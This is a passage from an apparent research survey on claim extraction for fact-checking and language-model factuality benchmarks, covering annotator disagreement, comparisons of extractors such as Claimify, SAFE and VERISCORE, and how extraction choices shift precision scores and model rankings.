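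Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that Uscinski and Butler chose their examples badly, taking some from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and that they gave no figures for how common the faults were. Amazeen also presents a study in which fact-checkers' conclusions were highly consistent. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), Amazeen's work on consistency compared verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential elections.

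Fact-checkers who agree on verdicts may still select different statements to check, or find different claims in the same statement. The Wikipedia article *Fact checking* cites a study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser that found "substantial differences in the questions asked and the answers offered" by fact-checkers.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, makes the more basic objection that agreement among fact-checkers can't show whether they all have access to the truth or share the same political bias. The argument also applies to checkability labels, because even perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 1) would not show that their labels were correct.

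Uscinski also distinguishes verifiable facts from claims about the future and from contestable claims about the causes of political, social and economic events. A recent example of a causal claim is Donald Trump's remark "I've stopped six wars", which PolitiFact rated as mostly false. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that the rating is a difference of opinion, because no one can establish what would have happened without Trump. If the remark were split, a checker could verify whether the fighting had stopped, but the claim that Trump stopped it would remain contestable. Decomposition therefore addresses Uscinski and Butler's complaint about treating several facts as one, but not their complaint about predictions or Uscinski's point about causes.

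The Full Fact volunteers' labels offer some support for this distinction. For every 100 statements that a majority labelled as being about quantities, there were about 60 recorded disagreements involving that category. The figure was about 160 for predictions, 260 for causes and correlations, and 270 for laws and official rules, even though a checker can often look up laws and rules. Laws and causes were the two rarest categories, and rare categories tend to have high ratios because there are so many other sentences that volunteers can confuse with them. The pattern is consistent with Uscinski's view but isn't strong evidence for it.

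### Whether disagreement is noise

If annotators disagree about what is checkable because of careless mistakes, a majority vote will correct most of them. Schmidt and colleagues argue that disagreement instead shows that the guidelines are incomplete, and that researchers should revise them until annotators agree. Some sentences may also be only partly checkable, or have several reasonable readings, in which case no vote or guideline can produce a single right answer.

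Carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, annotators disagreed most on sentences that at least one of them had already marked as doubtful, and people rarely notice a careless mistake as they make it. The Full Fact volunteers' disagreements were also concentrated between two categories. Unclear guidelines and unclear sentences could each produce these patterns, and the existing studies can't separate the two because they have too few annotators per sentence and don't vary the instructions.

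A better experiment would begin with about 20 annotators for each sentence. Suppose a sentence is clearly checkable, but each person has a 10% chance of labelling it wrongly. Three annotators will fail to agree unanimously 27% of the time, so a two-to-one split is weak evidence that a sentence is ambiguous. With 20 annotators, the chance that eight or more label it wrongly is less than one in a thousand, so an eight-to-twelve split would almost certainly reflect something other than random mistakes.

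Having the same people label the sentences again a few weeks later would show how consistent each person is. Someone who changes their answer may have been careless or unsure the first time. If people repeat their own answers but still disagree with one another, they are applying different standards or reading the sentences differently.

To find out whether annotators disagree because of the guidelines or because the sentences are vague, researchers could give half of them a general definition and the other half explicit rules for predictions, causes, implied claims and introductions to lists. Disagreement that disappears under the explicit rules came from the guidelines. They could also reword some sentences, as Ni and colleagues did when they changed "Birmingham is small" to a comparison of its population with London's. If annotators agree on the reworded version but not on the original,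 the original was too vague.

A study would need annotators with different political views, since a uniform group can't reveal a bias that all its members share. Fact-checkers who hadn't seen the annotators' labels would then try to check each statement, to test whether the labels predict which statements evidence can settle.

Some sentences would probably still divide annotators. For these, a benchmark could record, rather than the majority's choice, the share of annotators who called the sentence checkable. An extractor would then lose fewer points for agreeing with nine of 20 annotators than for contradicting all 20.

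## Whether automatic extraction can stand in for human annotators

Models now extract the claims in most factuality benchmarks. They are good at writing claims that follow from the source text, but less reliable at selecting which claims to include and at detecting which are missing from a list.

### Cost, consistency and shared blind spots

Manual annotation is too slow to cover the thousands of answers needed to compare a dozen models, and even trained annotators disagree about which sentences contain a claim. A model is far cheaper and applies the same written instructions to every answer. Other researchers can repeat the extraction and get much the same list of claims until the developer withdraws that version of the model.

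The main objection to automatic extraction is that the extractor may share the weaknesses of the model it helps to assess. If both models tend to leave out conditions or treat vague phrases as clear, the extractor will miss these faults. A shared factual error does less harm at this stage, because the extractor only has to copy the false claim for a checker to find it. An extractor that has the fact right can do more harm, because it may silently correct the mistake before the claim is checked.

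*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tests for a related bias, in which a model judging claims favours those from its own answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the same four sets of 400 claims, each set drawn from a different model's answers. They agreed on about 92% of the claims from Gemini's answers and 92% of those from GPT-4o's, so neither seemed to favour its own. But Gemini had extracted all the claims, so the test couldn't reveal a bias in extraction.

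Researchers also use models to judge extractors, which can make the evaluation circular. The scoring model in *DecMetrics* was trained on claims that the language model Qwen3-32B had extracted from Wikipedia summaries. It was 99% accurate on test examples made the same way, but only 83% and 72% accurate on two standard datasets in which people had judged entailment. Three models trained on those datasets scored at least 92% on them, but did worse than the *DecMetrics* model on its test examples. Each model did best on data like its training data, so a high score against model-written claims doesn't show agreement with people.

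### Choosing the same sentences as people

Metropolitansky and Larson made the most direct comparison with human labels. They ran six methods on BingCheck, the dataset of Copilot answers, and checked whether each method found factual content in the same sentences as their annotators. The annotators had found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. In the table, recall is the share of those sentences that a method also selected, and specificity is the share of the other sentences that it left out. AFaCTA, by Ni and colleagues, and Factcheck-GPT, by Wang and colleagues, only classify sentences, while the other four methods extract claims.

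| Method | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 79.0% | 96.1% | 56.5% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| AFaCTA | 79.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| VERISCORE | 98.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| SAFE | 64.3% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 63.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 63.7% | 77.5% |

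SAFE and DnD extracted claims from almost every sentence. Their F1 scores are fairly high only because most of the sentences did contain a claim. A program that marked every sentence as factual would have an F1 of 77.3%, almost the same as DnD's. Neither method's prompt includes instructions for sentences that contain no facts, so their low specificity doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise an opinion.

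VERISCORE rarely included a sentence that people had rejected, but it missed about a third of those they had accepted. Some of these omissions may reflect its narrower definition of a verifiable claim. All six methods used GPT-4o, so the differences between them come from the prompts and procedures, some of which can lead the model to accept nearly every sentence.

Claimify came close to the accuracy of an individual annotator. It differed from the final label on 8.2% of sentences, compared with about 6.5% for an average annotator. The annotator figure is half of the estimated 13% of sentences on which two annotators disagreed, since the final label always matched one of theirs. The comparison favours the annotators because their own votes helped to determine the labels, but it also favours Claimify because its creators settled the disputes and left out the sentences it had flagged as too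 ambiguous.

### Capturing all the facts in a sentence

An extractor can select the right sentence and still fail to capture its facts accurately. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One extractor lists the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another lists the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. They score the same in the first test because both found factual content in the sentence, but only the second extractor captured the numbers and left out the opinion.

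A model measures this difference by dividing each sentence into elements, or separate pieces of information, and labelling each one verifiable or unverifiable. It then checks whether the extracted claims cover each element. A verifiable element counts as a success if the claims state or imply it. An unverifiable element counts as an error only if a claim states it outright, because a claim may imply something incidentally. If the elements of the flag sentence are "iconic", "50 stars" and "13 stripes", the second extractor gets all three right and the first gets none.

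| Extractor | Recall of verifiable elements | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 76.9% | 86.3% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 74.6% | 84.4% |
| VERISCORE | 56.1% | 96.9% | 64.7% | 71.5% |

VERISCORE had the second-highest accuracy of the four extractors on whole sentences but the lowest on elements, because it missed 44% of the verifiable elements. Claimify still leads, but it missed about one in eight verifiable elements. Its lead in F1 is also less impressive than it looks, because an extractor that covered every element, including the opinions, would have an F1 of about 88%. This estimate is based on about 79% of the elements being verifiable, as the figures imply.

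In this test, GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged them. It also defined the list of elements used to check the claims, so a fact it tends to overlook could be missing from both. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences and found that 95% met all their quality criteria. They agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

The element scores also cover only the 81% of sentences for which GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on whether the sentence contained anything verifiable. This keeps the two tests consistent, but it removes the sentences most likely to show where the model's judgement differs from people's. All the answers came from one chatbot that based them on web searches, so the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

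### Adding nothing to the source text

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested entailment, using GPT-4o to judge whether each claim followed from its sentence, the context and the question. The pass rates were 99.2% for VERISCORE, 99.0% for Claimify, 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnD. DnD also extracted the most claims, so about 3,000 of its 27,717 failed, compared with about 120 of Claimify's 12,406.

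The researchers labelled 80 of the claims without seeing GPT-4o's judgements and disagreed with it on five, or 6%. SAFE scored 2.4 points lower than Claimify, and GPT-4o's mistakes could therefore partly explain that gap. DnD's 10-point shortfall is harder to explain that way.

### Matching claims that people wrote themselves

BingCheck's human labels apply to whole sentences, so they can't show whether models write the same claims as people. That comparison requires claims that people wrote without a model's draft. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) introduced such a dataset, FEVERFact, with about 17,000 claims from 4,400 Wikipedia sentences. Annotators had written the claims years earlier for the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They saw each sentence with its neighbours and the page title, and wrote two to five claims about it.

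The record of which sentence each claim came from had since been lost, so Ullrich and colleagues used an entailment model to match the claims to sentences again. In a sample of 89 sentences, 94.4% fitted the whole group of claims matched to them.

The dataset comes with six automatic measures:

- **Atomicity:** a model finds no more than one relation between entities in the claim.
- **Fluency:** a grammar-correction model can't improve the claim.
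- **Decontextualisation:** Choi and colleagues' rewriting model leaves the claim unchanged.
- **Faithfulness:** a scoring model finds the claim consistent with the source text.
- **Focus:** the share of the extracted information that also appears in the human claims.
- **Coverage:** the share of the information in the human claims that the extractor captured.

The last two reuse the faithfulness score. If C is the extractor's list and G is the human list, then

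focus = (1/|C|) Σ faithfulness of each claim in C to the whole of G

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ faithfulness of each claim in G to the whole of C

Ullrich and colleagues compared five extractors. GPT-4 Turbo received only three examples. They trained a version of Mistral 7B and two versions of T5, a much smaller model, on the human claims. The fifth, QACG, is an older system that turns each name in a text into a question and answer, and then into a claim. People graded 1,110 of the extracted claims, with these results:

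| Extractor | Clear on its own | Faithful | Focus | Coverage | Harmonic mean of focus and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| T5, one claim at a time | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| T5, all claims at once | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| QACG | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

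GPT-4 Turbo's low focus is a poor measure of its ability. Annotators wrote claims only about the middle sentence of each three-sentence passage, but the researchers deliberately didn't tell the models which sentence that was. The human lists are also incomplete, containing only about 67% of the words in the middle sentence's names. If the three sentences hold similar amounts of information and the annotators recorded two thirds of what was in the middle one, an extractor that perfectly listed every claim in the passage would have a focus of about 0.22. The trained models did better because they had learned from examples to concentrate on the middle sentence.

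Coverage is a fairer test of GPT-4 Turbo. It captured only 79% of the information that people had thought worth recording, even in short encyclopedic passages.

The automatic measure passed fewer claims as able to stand alone than people did. It passed 77% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims, while people passed 96%. The measure fails any claim that Choi and colleagues' model edits, and the model sometimes edits claims that are already clear.

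### Missing conditions and links between sentences

Wikipedia sentences are mostly self-contained, but sentences in answers that explain or argue often depend on one another, which makes claims harder to extract. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran SAFE on answers from two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four people examined the 451 resulting claims and found 12.7% of them incomplete. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts about causes, conditions or timing per answer.

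Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted only the claim that the price could drop by that much. Another 38% contained an ambiguous name or concept, so an extractor that only resolved references would not fix most of the incomplete claims.

These omissions can hide errors. In a second set of answers, chosen because SAFE had made many such mistakes, people completed the claims by hand. This changed the verdict on 24.9% of the revised claims, usually for the worse, with fewer supported and more contradicted.

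VERIFACT, Liu and colleagues' system, tries to automate these repairs. A single model was poor at identifying incomplete or missing claims, with an average kappa of 0.33 against the human labels. The system therefore combines three models and acts on any problem that at least one of them flags. This catches 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones, but it also produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues consider false alarms harmless because a revised claim will still be correct. But Gunjal and Durrett's experiments showed that unnecessary context can cause a checker to reject a claim it would otherwise have accepted.

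In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) trace many failures to extracting claims one sentence at a time. They inspected 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and counted 39 failures. Some claims were too vague to check, such as "There are two types of knowledge." Others repeated facts from earlier sentences, which an extractor can't avoid if it has no record of the claims it has already extracted.

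An extractor that works sentence by sentence can also miss facts spread over several sentences. One answer described automated screening of online products and, several sentences later, human review. Wan and colleagues argue that the extractor should have listed the claim that moderation has these two steps. This is debatable, because the extractor would have to assemble that claim from separate sentences.

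The FaStFact system extracts claims from chunks of several sentences instead of one sentence at a time, so a 30-sentence answer split into chunks of 15 needs two runs of the extractor instead of 30. The number of claims came closest to the human count when chunks had at least 28 sentences, so larger chunks saved money without making the count less accurate.

However, an extractor can produce the right number of claims and still choose the wrong ones. Larger chunks produce shorter lists, which could mean that the extractor has removed repetition or that it has skipped facts, and the chunk-size test can't distinguish between the two.

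Wan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for claims that VERISCORE had missed. The number of missing claims, as a percentage of those extracted, ranged from 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1's answers to 18.7% for GPT-4o's. An extractor that misses more claims in some models' answers than in others' could bias comparisons between the models. But Gemini's counts may not be reliable either, because it attributed most of the omissions to a relevance check, which VERISCORE doesn't have.

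### A 2026 check of 410 claims

The 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) had far fewer faults. Two authors checked the lists and found one unfaithful claim, 13 claims that couldn't be understood on their own, and three claims missing from the lists.

Three missing claims in 15 answers is 0.2 per answer, compared with 1.24 in Liu and colleagues' study. The newer model may account for some of this improvement. The texts were also easier, because biographies and collections of facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains have fewer conditions and arguments to lose. The two studies also looked for omissions differently. Liu and colleagues used a program to find words in the answer that appeared in none of the claims, and their annotators then examined each of these gaps. Without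 this help, a reader can easily overlook a missing fact when the list of claims seems complete.

Most of the other comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer wording errors, but a recent benchmark may still use an old extractor, as Niwa and colleagues' benchmark does. A more capable model also can't resolve questions on which people disagree, such as whether a piece of general advice contains a factual claim.

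### People correcting a model's draft

Having annotators correct a model's draft saves time and keeps a person responsible for the result, but the draft may influence what they consider a reasonable list of claims.

Wan and colleagues built their benchmark for testing FaStFact by having ten annotators correct the claims FaStFact had extracted from 400 answers. Per answer, the annotators left an average of 14.8 claims unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. They therefore left 87% of FaStFact's claims unchanged, and these made up about 83% of the final list.

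Wan and colleagues then used these lists to compare FaStFact with other systems. FaStFact's claim count differed from the human count by an average of 3.4 per answer, compared with 7.3 for VERISCORE and 14.3 for SAFE. FaStFact may well be better, but the comparison favours it because annotators might have accepted much finer splitting if they had started with SAFE's longer lists.

Liu and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. Their annotators produced the reference lists of facts by revising SAFE's claims, completing those that lacked context and adding missing ones. VERIFACT also starts with SAFE's method and makes the same kinds of repairs. It covered 87.1% of the facts in the lists, compared with 77.5% for SAFE and 60.0% for FACTSCORE, with GPT-4o judging the matches. An extractor that divided the text differently from SAFE might capture the same information but match the lists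 less well.

High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out anchoring, because two people who start with the same draft will agree wherever they both leave it alone. When Wan and colleagues had annotators correct the same answers, the annotators' decisions to keep, revise or remove a claim matched 93.6% of the time. Since annotators kept 87% of claims unchanged, their decisions would have matched about 77% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.72. Both figures cover only claims that were in the draft, so they don't show whether the annotators agreed on what was missing.

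None of these studies tested how much the draft influenced the result. Researchers could measure this by giving one group of annotators a draft from one extractor, a second group a draft from a different extractor, and a third group only the source text. If the final lists resembled the drafts more than the lists made from scratch, the drafts would have shaped the human standard. A simpler check would be to have annotators list the facts in a small share of answers before seeing any draft, which would give a rough estimate of what drafts cause people to overlook.

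### Automatic extraction by AI developers

AI developers such as OpenAI also rely on automatic extraction, and the extraction mistakes that matter most depend on the kind of score they report. Suppose an extractor misses 12% of facts at random, about the share Claimify missed in the element test. Precision stays the same on average, because the extractor is equally likely to miss true and false facts. But an answer with exactly one error will appear to have none 12% of the time, so the measured share of answers with errors, the kind of figure OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra, will be too low.

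A checker that sees only the extracted claims could mark a correct answer wrong because a single claim misrepresents it. If 1% of claims are unfaithful and each answer yields 20 claims, about 18% of answers will have at least one unfaithful claim. OpenAI reduces this risk by showing the checker the full answer, but this doesn't help with omissions, because the checker judges only the listed claims.

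## How extraction choices change scores, rankings and labels

Suppose an answer contains six verifiable claims, five of which the evidence supports, and four unverifiable statements, such as opinions and advice. If the extractor keeps only the verifiable claims, the answer's factual precision is 5/6, or 83%. If it keeps all ten statements, precision falls to 5/10, or 50%, because the checker finds no support for the four unverifiable ones. If it also adds four trivial truths, such as "3.2 is a number", precision rises to 9/14, or 64%.

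Counting unverifiable statements can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose another model avoids opinions and advice, and evidence supports seven of its ten claims. Its precision is 70% whether or not unverifiable statements count. It ranks below the original model if only verifiable claims count, and above it if everything counts.

### How the extractor sets K

The F1@K score that Song and colleagues use combines precision with the number of supported claims. If an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

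F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

An answer with five supported claims out of six scores 10/16, or 0.63, if K is 10, and 10/12, or 0.83, if K is 6. When an answer has exactly K claims, its score equals its precision.

Because K is the median length of all the models' claim lists in a domain, the extractor sets both the target and the claims counted towards it. This does little harm if the extractor treats every answer alike. If it splits every claim in two, S, T and K all double and the scores stay the same. But uneven treatment can favour one answer over others. With K at 10, the exhaustive list above scores 0.50, and adding the four trivial truths to that answer alone raises its score to 0.75. If the extractor pads every answer in the same way and K rises to 14, the score is 0.64.

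K also depends on which models take part. Suppose model A has five supported claims out of six, and model B has eight out of 12. With K at 6, model A leads by 0.83 to 0.80. If the researchers add several models that give long answers and the median, and therefore K, rises to 10, model B leads by 0.73 to 0.63, although neither model's answers have changed. *TriQua* measures only precision, partly because choosing K adds another subjective decision.

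### Splitting the same biographies in seven ways

These examples are invented, but researchers have also compared extractors on the same real texts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues used the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, with 500 people per model. They split the sentences into claims in seven ways and scored each set with the same checker.

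Three of the prompts came from FACTSCORE, the WiCE dataset, and a paper by Chen and colleagues. Wanner and colleagues wrote a fourth, based on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements are built from atomic ones. Its worked examples break sentences into single properties and relations between two things. The researchers also tried FACTSCORE's prompt with only one fixed example, a prompt that included a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and a method that used a grammatical parser to find the claims and a language model only to make them fluent.

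| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from their sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| FACTSCORE prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FACTSCORE prompt, one fixed example | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
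| Parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

Extracting more claims does not necessarily change the average score. The Russell-inspired prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. Finer splitting changes precision only if it multiplies true and false claims by different factors. Across the six methods that used a language model to split the text, the average score varied by only 2.3 points.

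The parser lowered the average by about ten points, largely because it produced bad claims. It derived "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, and "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Such claims lower the score of the model that wrote the biography, although the error is the extractor's. When Wanner and colleagues removed every claim that didn't follow from its source sentence, the parser's average rose to 27.6%, still at least eight points below the others.

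The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. Chen and colleagues' prompt and FACTSCORE's use the same examples but different instructions, and they produced almost the same number of claims and almost the same score. The Russell-inspired prompt, which has a similar instruction but different examples, produced about a third more claims.

Wanner and colleagues recommend their own method because it produces the most claims supported by the source sentence. They argue that a finer list of claims locates errors more precisely. But a method can also raise this count by padding the list. One example in their later work is the claim that the astronaut Michael Collins was born before the year he took part in the Apollo 11 mission. This follows from the source sentence, but it adds another near-certain truth to the list.

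### Adding context to the same biographies

Rewriting claims changed the scores much more than splitting them differently. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner and colleagues used the same 12 sets of biographies and varied both the order of splitting and rewriting and the context the checker saw. The table shows some of the results.

| Claims that the checker judged | Context shown with the claim | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B |
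|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | None | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Split, then rewritten | None | 46.0% | 71.8% | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| Rewritten, then split | None | 44.6% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 57.2% |
| Split only | Original sentence | 41.5% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Split only | Rewritten claim | 46.4% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| DnD's short claims | DnD's rewritten claims | 51.6% | 69.4% | 65.4% | 61.5% |
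| Rewritten, then split | Rewritten sentence | 61.5% | 73.5% | 69.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4's biographies can score 51% or 74% on factuality, depending on how an extractor prepares the claims and what the checker reads with them. Filtering the claims with CORE removed close to half of them but changed no average score by more than four points.

Part of the increase probably comes from correcting wrong verdicts. A checker may reject a true claim such as "She has appeared in several television series" because the claim doesn't identify "she". When Wanner and colleagues compared DnD's short claims with its rewritten ones, about 16% of the verdicts changed from false to true and only about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved a claim in which a name had replaced a pronoun.

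But the checker may also have become too lenient. It was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA from 2023, which is very weak by current standards. In one of the paper's examples of a successful rewrite, the checker rejected the short claim, which was true, but accepted a partly false rewrite that describes Prince Daniel of Sweden as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is his brother-in-law.

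The 61.5% average is especially doubtful. The prompt contains the rewritten sentence as context, followed by a claim taken from that sentence to be judged true or false. Since the sentence nearly always states the claim, a small model judging the claim could mistake the context for evidence. Adding the context raised the score of Dolly 12B, one of the least accurate models, from 24.1% to 46.5%. Wanner and colleagues had no human verdicts for these claims, so the experiment shows how much the score can change but not which score is most accurate.

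*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that this checker, which both of these studies used, does not perform best on claims as small as those FACTSCORE's prompt produces. A change in score may therefore partly reflect how well the size of the claims suits the checker. The paper proposes training the extractor to produce claims of the size a given checker handles best. That could make verdicts more accurate, but two benchmarks with different checkers would then also split the same answer differently.

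### Whether model rankings survive

Rankings changed much less than scores. Four of the seven splitting methods in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* put all 12 models in the same order. The WiCE prompt and the single-example version of FACTSCORE's prompt swapped a few models that were next to each other in the ranking. The models in each swapped pair scored within four points of each other under FACTSCORE's usual prompt.

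The parser changed the top of the ranking. GPT-4 led Alpaca 65B by nine points under FACTSCORE's prompt, but with the parser it came third, about a point behind Alpaca 65B. Only 83% of the claims the parser extracted from GPT-4's text followed from their source, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B. Removing the claims that did not follow put GPT-4 back ahead of Alpaca 65B, but not ahead of ChatGPT. An extractor that makes more mistakes on complicated sentences therefore lowers the scores of models that write them.

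In the tests with added context, the ranking was nearly as consistent as Wanner and colleagues describe. GPT-4 always came first, but ChatGPT dropped from second to fourth, behind Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT, in the setting with the highest average. GPT-4's lead over the small Alpaca 7B was 16 points when the claims were only split, 22 when they were split and then rewritten, and five in the highest-scoring setting. Someone deciding whether a better model is worth its price would draw different conclusions from these figures.

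Two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still put different models first. When Wanner and colleagues repeated FACTSCORE's evaluation with a newer extraction model, their scores correlated at 0.98 with the published ones. But ChatGPT had led GPT-4 by 60.4% to 59.9% in the published results, and GPT-4 led by 55.9% to 52.2% in the new ones. The change of extractor may not be the main reason, because Wanner and colleagues also scored refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which FACTSCORE leaves out.

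Different claim formats can also produce similar rankings of individual answers. In *TriQua*, three extractors that divide text in quite different ways were used to score ChatGPT's biographies, and their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.91 across five underlying models.

All this evidence comes from biographies, which contain few opinions and little advice for extractors to disagree about. They are therefore a poor guide to what happens when extractors select different statements. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one kind of task doesn't necessarily correlate with its score on another, so a stable ranking on biographies is weak evidence that the ranking would be stable on medical advice or long explanations.

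### When splitting improves a verdict

Extraction also affects whether individual verdicts are right. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies report better fact-checking after splitting text into claims and others report worse. It explains this as a trade-off between the accuracy gained from simpler claims and the noise that splitting introduces. *TriQua* lists the mistakes that Hu and colleagues identify: leaving out context, creating ambiguity, splitting too finely and altering the original meaning.

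Even perfect splitting can add noise if a checker has to give one verdict for the whole statement. Suppose a true sentence contains four claims and the checker judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If all four claims must pass, it will accept the sentence about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Factual precision is less sensitive because each wrong verdict removes only a quarter of the sentence's credit.

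*MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting each statement into two to four atomic facts and accepting it only if the document supported all of them. Across several datasets, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and results for specialised checkers were mixed. Splitting multiplied both the time and cost of checking by two to four, so the paper recommends against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

Numerical claims are a counterexample. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims involving numbers, found that breaking a claim into questions about its parts improved verdicts. The gain was largest for claims labelled "Conflicting", and the paper attributes it to better evidence for partly correct claims. When a complicated claim is left whole, a system may accept it after finding evidence for only part of it, a recurring pattern in the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced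 Claim Verification*.

Akhter and colleagues argue that the conflicting results depend on whether each smaller claim has its own evidence and whether the verdicts on those claims are reliable. They tested this by having Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, judge whole rumours from Twitter. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

| What the model received | F1 |
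|---|---|
| Whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, each with matching evidence and its correct verdict | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims, each with matching evidence but no verdict | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence and its correct verdict | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence but no verdict | 0.581 |

The highest score comes from an unrealistic setting where people had already checked every smaller claim and the model only had to combine their verdicts. Without those verdicts, splitting the rumour did slightly worse than leaving it whole when each smaller claim had matching evidence, and slightly better when each had all the evidence.

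When Qwen3-14B predicted the missing verdicts, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated, though these figures come from a smaller test set. On MMM-Fact, a large fact-checking dataset with neither matching evidence nor verdicts for the smaller claims, splitting claims lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting made no clear difference on COVID-Fact.

The kind of error in the verdicts on the smaller claims also mattered. A second model often answered "unverified", and Akhter and colleagues argue that a missing verdict misleads the final judgement less than a wrong one. But this model detected only 4% of the false smaller claims, compared with 31% for Qwen3-14B. A model that cautious is unsuitable for a benchmark meant to find errors.

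### True claims that form a false biography

Factual precision can give a false text a perfect score, because it treats a text as true if every claim in it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this can happen when a model merges two people. Llama 2 wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football coach's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography scores 100% even though it describes no real person.

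To detect this, Chiang and Lee put claims into the same group if a reader without outside knowledge would think they were about the same person. They then find the real person who best matches each group and check the whole group against that person's Wikipedia page. If Aᵢ is a group of claims, Cᵢ is the matching page and A is the full list of claims, the new score is

D-FActScore = (number of claims in each Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports, added over all groups) / |A|

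A biography that clearly separates two people of the same name keeps its full score, because each person's claims form their own group. If a biography mixes them, the claims about the wrong person count as errors. One generated biography of John Hemming combined details of three people, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages about a name and asked for a biography. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models by both methods:

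| Model | FACTSCORE | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | Real people described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 leads Tulu 2 by 2.9 points on FACTSCORE but trails it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama 2 is good at copying sentences from the passages, which makes each claim accurate, while Tulu 2 is better at distinguishing people who share a name. The names were chosen to cause this confusion, so scores would drop much less from FACTSCORE to D-FActScore for ordinary biographies. The automatic version of D-FActScore also ranks Tulu 2 above Llama 2, but it overestimates both models' scores by five to eight points.

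An extractor could expose some of these errors without a new score. If it rewrote the claim about 1970 as "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", a careful checker would reject it. Adding the coach's profession instead would hide the error, as in the Ann Jansson example.

A text made of true claims can be false because it merges different people, but also because it links the claims wrongly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other. D-FActScore wouldn't detect the error, because each fact passes on its own. A checker can reject the causal link only if the extractor lists it as a claim.

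### Faulty labels in benchmarks for checkers

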